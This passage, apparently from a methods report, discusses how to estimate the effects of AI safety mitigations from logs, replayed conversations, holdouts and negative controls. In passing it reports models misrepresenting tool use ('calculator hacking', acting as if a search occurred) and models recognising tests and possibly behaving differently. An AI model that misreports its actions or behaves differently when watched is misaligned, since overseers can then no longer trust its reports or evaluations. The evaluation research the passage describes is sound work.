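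Topic labels record a prompt's subject but may lose its intent, so a question about preventing poisonings can share a label with one about causing them. Matching pairs each treated prompt with a similar untreated one. It preserves whatever the similarity measure captures, but prompts that differ by one word can carry very different risks. If the routing rule is fixed, the prompts in every matched pair must also differ in some feature the router uses. If that feature affects harm, matching does not remove the resulting bias.

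Veitch and colleagues trained embeddings for the purpose. They adapted BERT, an early language model, to do three tasks at once: predict the treatment, predict the outcome under each treatment, and fill in missing words. The first two tasks preserve information relevant to confounding, and the third encourages the model to represent language well. For testing, they took about 90,000 Reddit comments and 11,778 computer-science papers and simulated the outcomes, so that they knew the true effects:

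| Summary of the text | Reddit comments (true effect 1.00) | Papers (true effect 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.24 | 0.14 |
| Word counts | 1.17 | 0.13 |
| Topics | 1.20 | 0.07 |
| BERT embedding, not trained for the task | −15.0 | −0.25 |
| BERT embedding trained on treatment and outcome | 1.07 | 0.07 |

Adjusting for topics worked as well as adjusting for the trained embedding on papers, but it removed little of the bias on Reddit. Adjusting for a general-purpose embedding was far worse than not adjusting at all, so putting a thousand such numbers into a regression could make the estimate worse.

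The trained embedding also failed in some cases. When confounding on Reddit was weak and the outcome noisy, adjustment moved the estimate from 0.99 to 1.50 or 2.07, depending on the estimator. Rare harm is a noisy outcome, so a developer could have the same problem. In another test, where part of the confounding came from outside the text, the adjusted estimates got worse as that part grew but remained better than the unadjusted ones.

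### Discarding what only predicts treatment

An embedding trained to predict treatment will learn a fixed routing rule if it can, and overlap then disappears again. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, address this by keeping only what predicts the outcome. Applied to a router, their method has three steps:

1. Train a language model to predict the chance of harm from the prompt, once with the mitigation and once without.
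2. Use those two predictions as the only covariates, and estimate each message's propensity score from them.
3. Combine the predictions and the scores in a doubly robust estimate.

In the example of the alarming words, every high-risk prompt would get the same two predictions, 2.5% and 5%, whether or not it contained the words. The propensity score given those predictions would be 0.8, so overlap would hold. Gui and Veitch call the original violation "apparent" because the part of the text that confounds the comparison already had overlap. If the router's decision follows risk exactly, the violation is real and their method cannot remove it.

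A test of the method used 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes. The treatment was whether a review gave five stars or only one or two, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. Across eight settings, the method's average error was between 0.002 and 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for a simpler estimate that used the outcome predictions alone. The method did worse than the simpler estimate in one setting, which had low noise, weak confounding and no true effect. Its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 57% to 87% of the time, but the simpler estimate's intervals almost never did.

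The method could plausibly work for routers, though these tests concerned a property of the text and not a system's response to it. Its weakest step is the first, because for a prompt that the router always treats, the harm without the mitigation has to be predicted entirely from other prompts. The 471 harmful outputs in the first router example would give a language model very little to learn from. However, Gui and Veitch show that the method's intervals are valid in large samples if the prediction error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of texts, while the simpler method requires the faster rate of n^(−1/2).

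Zhang and Cai instead select a small number of words from each text. Their method penalises long selections and any remaining association between errors in predicting treatment and errors in predicting the outcome. In tests on intensive-care notes with simulated treatments and outcomes, the share of extreme propensity scores fell from 31% with the embedding of Veitch and colleagues to 11% with the selected words. The average error fell from 1.39 to 0.70 for the weighted estimate and from 0.35 to 0.26 for the doubly robust estimate.

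In these tests, a few keywords such as "sepsis" and "shock" determined both treatment and outcome, which suits a method that selects words. When Zhang and Cai spread the confounding over the whole document, selecting words produced more bias than using all of them. Prompts may be closer to this second case, because a prompt's danger often depends on how its parts combine. Their check on the errors is also designed for continuous outcomes. They note that discrete outcomes may need more flexible assumptions, and an outcome recorded as harmful or not harmful is discrete.

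### Using a language model to read the prompts

A newer option is to have a language model extract the confounders, for instance by labelling each prompt with the user's apparent intent. Unlike an embedding, the labels are easy to read and check, but they contain errors. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) treats the model's labels as noisy measurements and examines whether researchers can correct the resulting bias using published accuracy figures.

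Such bias can be large even when the labels look accurate. In the first router example, suppose a language model labels each prompt as high-risk or low-risk, and its errors are unrelated to routing and harm among prompts of the same true risk:

| Accuracy of the labels | Harm rate with the mitigation | Harm rate without it | Apparent change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.66% | 0.37% | +80% |
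| 99% | 0.38% | 0.57% | −34% |
| 100% | 0.34% | 0.68% | −50% |

Labels that are 90% accurate still make a good mitigation look harmful. Only a tenth of prompts are high-risk, so half of those labelled high-risk are actually low-risk. The router treats far more of the truly high-risk prompts, so the treated prompts under that label are riskier on average than the untreated ones. An operator who uses extracted labels should have people check a random sample, estimate the error rate for each risk level, and correct for it.

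Language models can also suggest what to extract. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), four models read summaries of observational studies and each proposed three unmeasured confounders per study. For a study of smoking and lung disease, all four named genetic susceptibility and workplace exposure to things like dust. These suggestions are reasonable, but they aren't necessarily real confounders.

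Other researchers use a model's internal representations in place of labels. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) extracts low-dimensional features that preserve everything needed to generate a text. These features therefore also contain whatever information a router used, so extracting them does not by itself restore overlap. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) sets out conditions for valid inference with such features, drawing on evidence that they vary along fewer dimensions than the length of their vectors suggests.

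### Evidence from routing research

The study by Tsiourvas and colleagues comes closest to the problem of a safety router. Frauen and colleagues cite it as evidence that correcting for past routing helps. The study assumes that an embedding of the query, with 768 or 2,048 numbers, is a sufficient set of covariates, and that every model had some chance of receiving every query.

One of their two datasets, SPROUT, has 44,241 prompts with answers from 13 models. To imitate a log, they kept one answer per prompt, choosing more accurate models more often, and trained routers on the result. With no penalty for cost, a router trained on all the answers scored 86.0. One trained on the imitation log without correcting for its bias scored 66.9. A simple correction raised this to 83.3, and their best method reached 85.0. But one corrected router did worse than the uncorrected one once the penalty for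 cost was moderately high.

The imitation log was much easier to work with than a real one. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, the rule for choosing models made the best model for a prompt at most 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the worst, which guaranteed good overlap. The test also measured whether routers chose well, which requires ranking the models correctly, but a developer who wants to know how much harm a mitigation prevented needs to estimate the size of the difference.

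Later routing research also leaves out the hardest case, a log from a safety router that sent every alarming prompt to the same model. *RouterWorld* (2026) includes a setting in which a new router learns from a log in which models were assigned uniformly at random, which guarantees overlap. *Meta-Router* (2025) corrects plentiful but biased preference ratings with a smaller set of reliable judgments.

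### What de-identified logs leave out

Operators often remove identifying information before they let analysts read prompts, which can invalidate the argument from context. The log may lose the user's history, which matters if the router reads past flags or the model receives notes from earlier conversations. Removing personal details can also change the text itself. If a user wrote "I'm 14" and the log no longer shows the age, the analyst adjusts for a different prompt from the one the model and the router read.

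If the router and the model both saw only the current conversation, and graders judge harm from the text, the analyst doesn't need the missing history. Otherwise, before removing anything, the operator can calculate what the analyst will need: the risk score, the number of past flags at the time of the conversation, an identifier for the system prompt, and the two predicted harm rates from Gui and Veitch's method. But after the text is removed, nobody can recalculate these values with a better model or extract a confounder that the operator overlooked.

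## Covariate sets tested against randomised experiments

An analyst cannot tell from the log alone whether a set of covariates is sufficient, but can check it using a randomised experiment on the same platform. Researchers first estimate the effect from the experiment. They then replace the randomised control group with people who went untreated without being randomised, adjust for each covariate set in turn, and see which estimate comes closest to the experimental result.

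### One related behaviour against thousands of others

*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) provides the most direct comparison of covariate sets. Eckles and Bakshy measured how much more likely Facebook users are to share a link after seeing a friend share it. Facebook withheld the friend's post for a small random percentage of user–link pairs. Users shared the link 0.130% of the time when they saw the post and 0.019% of the time when it was withheld, so seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely. The experiment covered 220 million pairs, and sharing was as rare as many kinds of harmful output.

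The researchers then replaced the randomised control group with 677 million pairs in which the user had not seen a friend's post. These users shared the link 0.0046% of the time. People tend to have friends with similar interests, so someone whose friends don't share a link is less likely to share it anyway. The raw comparison therefore made sharing look 28.5 times as likely when a user had seen a friend's post.

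To adjust for such differences, they estimated propensity scores separately for each website and compared users with similar scores. They expected the most important covariate to be the number of links from the same website that the user had shared in the previous six months. The "basic set" in the table is age, gender and general activity on Facebook, such as number of friends, days active and number of comments. The last column applies each set's proportional error to a mitigation that truly halves harm among the messages it treats.

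| Covariates adjusted for | Estimated relative risk | Overstated by | A true 50% fall in harm would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 320% | +110% |
| Age and gender | 22.4 | 231% | +65% |
| Basic set | 20.0 | 195% | +48% |
| Basic set, sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 | 71% | −15% |
| Age, gender, sharing from the same website | 8.9 | 31% | −35% |
| Basic set, sharing from the same website | 8.8 | 29% | −36% |
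| All of the above | 7.4 | 10% | −45% |
| Experiment | 6.8 | – | −50% |

People who favour small sets can point out that three well-chosen covariates did better than thousands of others. The researchers chose the decisive one in advance, based on their understanding of why people share links. Adding the rest of the basic set to that covariate reduced the error only from 31% to 29%.

Those who favour including more covariates can reply that the three covariates were not sufficient. The 95% interval for the estimate that used them, 7.9 to 9.8, excludes the experimental estimate, and nobody would have known this without the experiment. Adding the thousands of other behaviours removed about two-thirds of the remaining error and gave a result statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's. No addition in the table made the estimate worse, and the extra covariates barely reduced precision,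 with the margin of error on the untreated sharing rate rising from about 10% of the estimate to 11%.

That last result does not show that every pre-treatment covariate is safe to adjust for. Eckles and Bakshy describe the usual practice of looking for variables that cause sharing or reflect its causes, and their covariates fit that description. They did not deliberately add an instrument or a likely collider to measure the effect, nor did they test a minimal set derived from a causal graph.

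Other researchers now cite the study as a reason to use many covariates. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026), for example, cites it and adjusts for 164 covariates that describe newcomers' editing history, the text of their questions and the time they asked. The Facebook figures only partly support that choice, because most of the improvement came from one behaviour that closely matched the outcome.

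Adjusting for past behaviour also requires a record of it. Among the fifth of websites least popular before the study, all the covariate sets left roughly the same large bias, because hardly any users had shared links from those sites before. The most popular tenth of websites accounted for more than 58% of the cases in which someone saw a friend's post, so the good overall result mostly reflects established sharing habits.

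An error of this size can look small under a different effect measure. The raw estimate of the difference in sharing rates was 0.126 percentage points against a true 0.111, only 13% too high, because the untreated rate was tiny compared with the treated one. A developer cannot count on the difference being this accurate, because a mitigation is supposed to make the outcome rarer. The untreated rate is then the larger of the two, and an error in it can easily exceed the whole effect.

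### When the log omits what drove selection

A second group of Facebook experiments gave much worse results with even more covariates. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 advertising experiments with 1,673 outcomes in total. In each experiment, Facebook randomly chose users who could not see the advertisement. The researchers set that control group aside and compared users who saw the advertisement with eligible users who did not. They had more than 5,000 features for each user, including interests, activity, up to a month of earlier purchases or visits, and Facebook's own prediction of how the user would respond.

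They adjusted in two ways. One was to stratify users by propensity score, as in the link-sharing study. The other was double machine learning, a doubly robust method designed for flexible models with many covariates. It works as follows:

1. Split the users into three parts.
2. On two of the parts, train one model to predict who sees the advertisement and another to predict who buys.
3. On the remaining part, use the second model to predict each user's purchases, and use the first to weight the errors in those predictions when estimating the effect.
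4. Repeat until each part has served once as the remaining part, and average the three estimates.

Flexible models avoid overfitting by weakening the patterns they fit, which can leave some confounding in place. Combining the two models makes the estimate much less sensitive to small errors in either one. Testing on users outside the training data keeps accidental patterns in that data from distorting the result. Neither precaution helps with a confounder missing from the data.

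The researchers measured each effect as a lift, the percentage by which the advertisement increased the outcome among people who saw it. The median lifts were:

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity stratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

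Double machine learning came closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison did for about four outcomes in five, and it removed at least half the bias for 52% to 66% of them, depending on the step. It did worse than no adjustment for the remaining fifth, though noise may explain some of those cases.

Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Whether a user sees an advertisement depends on whether it enters an auction for space on the page, whether it wins, and whether the user scrolls far enough. Facebook ran a new auction each time, with updated predictions about the user and different competing advertisers. The researchers had the right kind of variables, but the values were often out of date, because most user features dated from the Sunday before the campaign and the predicted response came from the first auction in which the platform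 considered that user.

They could not test this explanation directly because Facebook had not kept the auction records. They cite one encouraging case, in which Tunuguntla built his own bidding system, kept detailed records of each bid, and recovered an experimental result. Large platforms have little reason to do the same, because they run billions of auctions a day and storing the records would cost more than running an experiment.

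If a system chooses partly at random, estimating effects can require logging far less than a full record of every auction. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) propose also storing, for each interaction, an item the system could have shown but didn't, and how probable that item was relative to the one it showed. They developed the method to measure the effects of content features. For a router with some randomness, the equivalent would be to record, at each decision, the probability of applying the mitigation.

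### The size of the effect decides how much error is tolerable

The two Facebook studies reached opposite verdicts, but their errors were not so different in size. A lift of 5% means that people bought 1.05 times as often as they would have without the advertisement, and a lift of 24% means 1.24 times, which is 18% higher than 1.05. The same calculation gives an error of 34% for the middle steps and 42% for the early ones. These figures are rough because they compare medians across many campaigns. Eckles and Bakshy's estimates were 31% too high with three covariates and 10% too high with the full set.

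The studies differed most in the size of the effect. Seeing a friend's post multiplied sharing by 6.8, so an estimate of 7.4 or even 8.9 supports much the same conclusion. A typical advertisement raised purchases by only 5%. If the best covariate set from the link-sharing study had also overestimated the advertisement's multiplier by 10%, the estimated lift would have been about 15%, three times the true lift.

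If a mitigation halves harm, errors of 18% to 42% would make the reduction appear to be only 29% to 41%. The developer would understate the benefit but still conclude that the mitigation works. If a mitigation reduces harm by 10%, the same errors would make it appear to increase harm by 6% to 28%. A covariate set that is good enough to evaluate a major new safeguard may therefore be too inaccurate to compare two versions of it.

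### When people choose for themselves

Neither study involved people choosing their own treatment, as users do when they turn on a safety setting. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008) examined that situation in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, using a doubly randomised preference trial. They randomly split psychology students into two groups. The 235 students in one group were randomly assigned a 15-minute lesson in either mathematics or vocabulary, while the 210 in the other chose between the two. All the students attended the same sessions and took the same tests, so the groups differed only in how students got into a lesson.

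Before the lessons, the students had answered questions about their abilities, grades, personality, anxiety about mathematics and liking for each subject. The table shows how many more points they scored in the subject they were taught:

| | Mathematics | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Students assigned at random | 4.01 | 8.25 |
| Students who chose, no adjustment | 5.01 | 9.00 |
| Students who chose, regression using the full list of covariates | 3.85 | 8.21 |
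| Students who chose, propensity scores from sex, age, marital status and ethnicity | 4.84 | 8.77 |

Regression with the full list of covariates removed 84% of the apparent bias for mathematics and 94% for vocabulary, while the four convenient covariates removed only 17% and 30%. Most of those four were only weakly correlated with the students' choices. Sex, age and marital status each had a correlation below 0.07 in absolute value with choosing vocabulary, compared with 0.39 for a preference for literature over mathematics.

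In *The Importance of Covariate Selection in Controlling for Selection Bias*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2010) used the same trial to find out which covariates, individually and in groups, had removed the bias. Pohl and colleagues ran a smaller version of the trial with 202 participants and concluded that the choice of covariates mattered a great deal and the method of analysis did not.

Eckles and Bakshy object that these trials were too small to support such conclusions. The experimental and raw estimates were statistically indistinguishable in all of them, so there may have been no bias to remove. With the reported standard errors, the gap in the table between the randomised students and those who chose is about 1.5 standard errors for mathematics and 1.2 for vocabulary, so the bias in "94% of the bias" could be zero. Comparisons between covariate sets are more reliable because they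 use the same students, but they show only that the sets give different answers, not which answer is right.

They also doubt that selection in the trials resembles real selection. Every student knew about both lessons and could attend either at no cost, whereas many users never find a setting or can't use it on their device.

*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) avoids both objections. It uses data from December 2022, when Microsoft was testing a new Windows feature. Microsoft switched the feature on for a random group of devices. Other users could turn it on themselves, and 4.5% of the devices in that second sample had it on. The recorded characteristics of the two samples were similar and overlapped well.

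The researchers used the same covariates to estimate the feature's effect on two outcomes. Adjusting for them recovered the experimental effect on a general measure of device performance, but not on the outcome that Microsoft had designed the feature to change. For that outcome, the best methods estimated a fall of 54%, when the true fall was 43%, and did barely better than no adjustment.

A covariate set can therefore be sufficient for one outcome and insufficient for another, even with the same treatment and users. The covariates were a standard list that the product team used in many analyses. They covered how much people used their devices, which affects general performance, but probably missed something specific to the targeted outcome. The data also lacked earlier values of either outcome, the kind of covariate that had helped most in the link-sharing study. Similarly, a safety team's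 standard list of account age, country and activity might be enough to remove confounding from a mitigation's estimated effect on conversation length but not from its estimated effect on harm.

The adjusted data correctly ranked groups of devices by how strongly the feature affected them, but exaggerated the effect in every group, by different amounts. In the most affected group, the estimated fall was 56 percentage points and the true fall was 46; in the least affected, they were 41 and 23. A developer could perhaps use such estimates to decide which users to protect first, but not to decide whether protecting the least affected group is worthwhile.

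Young and Dillon also disagree with the conclusion that the method of analysis hardly matters. With the covariates held fixed, badly tuned machine-learning models left as much bias in the general outcome as no adjustment. Removing devices that almost never had the feature on, about a third of the sample, brought the estimates closer to the truth. They recommend including a covariate when in doubt, provided that it is a possible confounder and not a collider or something the treatment could have changed. This is close to the inclusive camp's position, but someone still has to decide which covariates meet those conditions.

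### What carries over to safety mitigations

No one appears to have published this kind of test on a safety mitigation, or on any AI product with real users. The closest work on language models uses artificial logs. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of combining a confounded log with a small experiment, on summarisation and coding tasks for which they already had the models' outputs. No method was best throughout. Because the researchers generated the confounding themselves, the results cannot show how much confounding a real log contains or which covariates would remove it.

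The advertising results are probably too pessimistic for a router with good records, because its operator can store the exact score behind each decision, whereas advertisers' data lack the inputs to the auction. The stored score must be the one the router used at the time. A risk score recalculated by a newer classifier, or a flag count from a different day, would recreate the problem that Gordon and colleagues describe. However, auctions provided better overlap than a fixed routing rule does, because budgets, rival bids and scrolling added some chance to what similar users saw.

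Another reason for optimism is that a chatbot's log may contain the request itself, whereas researchers in the Facebook and Windows studies had to infer what people were likely to do from their past behaviour.

Settings that users choose are more like the Windows feature. For these, the evidence favours recording users' reasons for choosing them, or behaviour closely related to the harm, such as earlier requests of the same kind. A long list of general account data is a poor substitute, although it may remove some of the remaining bias.

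Users who adapt to the mitigation are the hardest case. The most useful covariate in the link-sharing study was a habit measured over the six months before the experiment, but users who start rewording refused requests, or who pick up a new evasion technique as it spreads, have no such history from before the launch. The results for unpopular websites suggest that adding more past behaviours won't help much, because none of them predicts who is about to try something new.

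A developer could run its own benchmark by withholding one mitigation from a small random share of messages and comparing the estimate from each covariate set with the experimental result. This would be most acceptable for a mitigation against minor harms. But a covariate set's success with one mitigation would be weak evidence that it would work for another. Facebook's advertising experiments used the same platform, method and groups of covariates, yet double machine learning removed at least 80% of the bias for only 20% to 42% of outcomes.

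## Estimates that need fewer covariates, and checks on a chosen set

An AI operator can send a stored conversation to a model again and change only the mitigation. This is close to showing the same person the same page with and without an advertisement, which an advertiser cannot do. It suggests a third answer to the dispute over large and small covariate sets, which is to design the comparison so that the choice of covariates matters less.

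### Replaying stored conversations

OpenAI has tested replay on a large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use it to forecast a new model's behaviour before release:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
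3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind of misbehaviour and calculate how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

To estimate a mitigation's effect, an operator would generate two responses to each context at the second step, one with the mitigation and one without. Both groups then contain the same contexts, so they cannot differ in prompt, user, date or anything unrecorded that shaped the conversation. Because the operator chooses when to apply the mitigation, the causal graph has no other arrows into it, so there are no back-door paths and no covariates to adjust for.

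Replay also solves the overlap problem, because an operator can replay a message without the mitigation even if the router would always have treated it.

Both responses should be newly generated. If an analyst compares a replayed response with the logged one, the estimated effect will include any difference between the replay system and the live product. In OpenAI's tests, that difference was sometimes large.

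### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who do not let OpenAI train on their data. A language model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use.

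The researchers compared replay with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had drawn misbehaviour from earlier models. These cover nine kinds of disallowed content, so the three changes of model give 27 changes in rate. Tables published by Williams and colleagues show how often each method predicted the direction of the change:

| Actual change in the rate | Replay correct | Challenging prompts correct |
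|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Replay was clearly better than challenging prompts at predicting large changes. However, three of the six misses for challenging prompts were on extremism, where no model failed on those prompts, so the method predicted no change. For small changes, neither method did much better than chance.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold in its forecast rates. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared replay with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. Replay came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was not more accurate overall (p = 0.66, so a result at least this favourable would occur about two times in three if replay had no advantage). It came closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose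 rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9.

The researchers registered their forecasts before the release and revised them after it, but before looking at the outcomes. The revised forecasts gave p = 0.20. The researchers then found a copying error in one of GPT-5.2's rates, which was listed as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 268. The error had made replay look better than it should have, and correcting it produced the final figure.

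The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues concede that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

Estimating a mitigation's effect should be easier than forecasting a rate. If the replay system misses half of all harmful outputs both with and without the mitigation, the estimated percentage reduction is still correct, although the estimated number of harmful outputs prevented is half the true value. The percentage may be wrong if the mitigation works through something that replay imitates badly, such as a web search. The study did not compare replay with a randomised experiment, so it did not directly test whether replay estimates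 effects correctly.

### Prompt-mix shift

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for GPT-5.4:

- its rate on replayed conversations from GPT-5.2's period, which was the forecast
- its rate on replayed conversations from its own period
- its rate in live use

The second and third rates come from the same model and period, so a gap between them shows how badly the replay system imitated the live product. The first and second come from the same model and replay system but use conversations from different sources, so a gap between them shows how far the mix of prompts had shifted. The two errors multiply, so they can cancel out. If the older prompts halve a forecast and the replay system doubles it, the forecast will look accurate despite both errors.

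Poor imitation caused most of the largest errors. The imitation was poor partly because the researchers generated responses with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed. With perfect imitation, the largest error would still have been about 2.5-fold.

That figure also matters outside replay, because a before-and-after comparison would show the gap between the first two rates if only the prompts had changed. A 2.5-fold shift could make a mitigation with no effect appear to cut harm by 60% or raise it by 150%. A mitigation that halves harm could appear to cut it by 80% or raise it by 25%.

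This was the worst of 20 results, and some of it may be chance. The forecast for extremism was 1.3 cases per 100,000, or two or three outputs in 200,000 conversations. The shift also includes changes in how often a subject comes up. OpenAI's figures from October 2025 largely exclude those changes because they compare responses within sensitive areas.

Rates also drift while a single model is in service. For the median kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within a release than between consecutive releases, though the largest changes were between releases. OpenAI altered its system prompts during these periods, so users did not cause all the drift. An operator planning a before-and-after comparison should therefore plot weekly rates from before the launch. A fall at launch that is no larger than the usual swings is poor evidence of an effect.

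An operator can also correct for a shift in prompts without listing what changed, by running one unchanged model on conversations from before and after the launch. If that model produces 1.3 times as much harm on the later conversations, and the harm rate in deployment has fallen to 0.65 of its old level, the mitigation itself multiplied the harm rate by 0.65/1.3 = 0.5. But if the mitigation changed what people write, dividing by 1.3 removes part of its effect, so the later sample should consist of messages that users wrote before they encountered it.

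### What replay leaves out

Replay stops after one response, but many users in Kireyev's data retried or escalated after a refusal. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting rates for whole releases and did not test a mitigation that works by refusing more requests.

Tools are a problem because an AI agent's next step may depend on files or websites that have changed since the original conversation, and because giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. The researchers instead had a second language model imitate the tools, and tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model was then shown a real session and a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. At first it chose the simulated session only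 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only network services. The original session is a less useful guide if the mitigation leads the agent to take different steps.

According to OpenAI, the method also cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so it is unsuitable for very rare harms.

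Outsiders can replay public conversations, but the results are less accurate. Williams and colleagues had an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour than for the rest, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools.

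### A random holdout

Withholding the mitigation from a small random share of accounts captures what replay misses, including retries and live tools. Randomization removes confounding without covariates, though some covariates can still improve precision.

A holdout causes additional harm. With 10 million messages like those in the running example, the router would treat 1.7 million. Withholding the mitigation from 1% of these would leave 17,000 messages untreated, which would lead to about 418 harmful outputs, 209 more than if they were treated. If we treat the messages as independent, the interval for the mitigation's reduction in harm would be 45% to 55%. A holdout of 0.1% would cause only 21 extra harmful outputs, but the interval would widen to 33% to 63%.

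Withholding the mitigation at random may be reasonable for mild profanity, but it is very hard to defend for encouragement of suicide. It is easier to defend if the safer model cannot yet serve everyone, because some users will go without it anyway and a lottery is a fair way to choose them. An operator can also restrict the lottery to messages near the router's threshold, where it is least clear that the mitigation is worthwhile, but the result then applies only to those messages.

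### The same prompts before and after a launch

An outside group with no access to logs can write its own prompts and send them before and after a launch. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, in *ChatGPT for Teens* (October 2026), did this when OpenAI introduced a set of protections for teenagers on 18 August 2026. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource:

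| Share of responses to the 201 prompts that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The prompts were identical, so a shift in prompt mix cannot explain the changes. The institute calls the launch a natural experiment but concedes that any change to the underlying model between July and late September is confounded with the new protections. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped separate the two effects, as an untreated score band does in difference-in-differences.

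The averages also depend on which prompts the testers wrote. Hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. Estimating the effect on real users from these results would require knowing how often teenagers raise each subject.

Test accounts may also lack the history that a mitigation relies on. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. Parents did receive alerts for accounts with weeks of such conversations. The institute concluded that alerts depend on accumulated history, but OpenAI told it that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent, and some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that.

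Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but 99% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations. Replayed conversations are therefore less likely than traditional evaluations to make a model behave better than it would in deployment.

### Simulated users

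Developers who want to test whole conversations sometimes have a language model play the user. They can give two copies of this simulated user the same description, assign the mitigation to one, and compare the resulting conversations. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that this method reintroduces confounding, even though the developer chooses which copy gets the mitigation.

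A short description such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves most of a person unspecified, and the language model fills in the rest based on the text that follows. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated user whose health coach uses technical language may become a serious athlete, while an initially identical user whose coach uses plainer language may become someone less active. They are then different people by the time they rate their coaches. Similarly, a simulated user who gets a refusal could become more determined than an initially identical user who gets an answer.

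Lin and colleagues tested for this by asking simulated users about traits that a conversation cannot change, such as race and citizenship. In some experiments, the users had just discussed a book or film with an assistant that either praised or criticized it. The answers often differed between the two groups, though for two of the smaller, older models they differed very little when the subject was films.

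The remedy is again to choose covariates, here by adding details to the description. In survey experiments, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the groups less alike for several models. Adding questions about the experiment's subject then made them more alike. Lin and colleagues look for the smallest set that works, because every added detail risks narrowing the simulated population. As in the Facebook link-sharing study, covariates closely related to the outcome were more useful than general demographics.

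### Outcomes the mitigation cannot affect

Their questions about race and citizenship are negative control outcomes, which analysts of ordinary logs can use too. According to Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, a valid one must meet two conditions:

1. The treatment does not affect it.
2. It shares the confounding that the analyst is worried about.

If the treatment still appears, after adjustment, to affect an outcome that it cannot affect, something is wrong with the comparison. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a well-known case. Older people who had a flu vaccine went to hospital less often during the flu season, but the association was nearly the same before the season began, when the vaccine could not have been preventing flu. Vaccinated people were probably healthier to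 begin with.

A natural check for a mitigation is to compare harm from the same accounts in the month before launch. If accounts that later received the mitigation already had half as much harm as similar accounts that did not receive it, a 50% difference after launch is no evidence that the mitigation works.

Harm before launch is also one of the best covariates. Once an analyst adjusts for it, the two groups match on it automatically, so comparing them on it can no longer reveal a problem. One solution is to adjust for harm in earlier months and keep the last month before launch for the check.

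Passing the check does not prove that a covariate set is sufficient. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's pitfalls, notes that two opposing biases can cancel and make the check pass, while measurement error can make it fail even without confounding. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide beforehand what counts as a null result.

They also describe a way to use many negative controls at once. The analyst estimates the treatment's "effect" on each, uses the spread of these false effects to measure typical bias, and widens or shifts the main result's interval to account for it. The original study used 37 controls in one application and 67 in another. An operator with a filter for one narrow subject could try using dozens of unrelated harms as controls, provided that their biases resemble the bias in the main comparison.

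### Using one covariate to test the rest

It is occasionally possible to get positive evidence that a set is sufficient. Hartwig, Tilling and Davey Smith (2024), in *Empirically assessing the plausibility of unconfoundedness in observational studies*, look for a covariate Z in the set with two properties:

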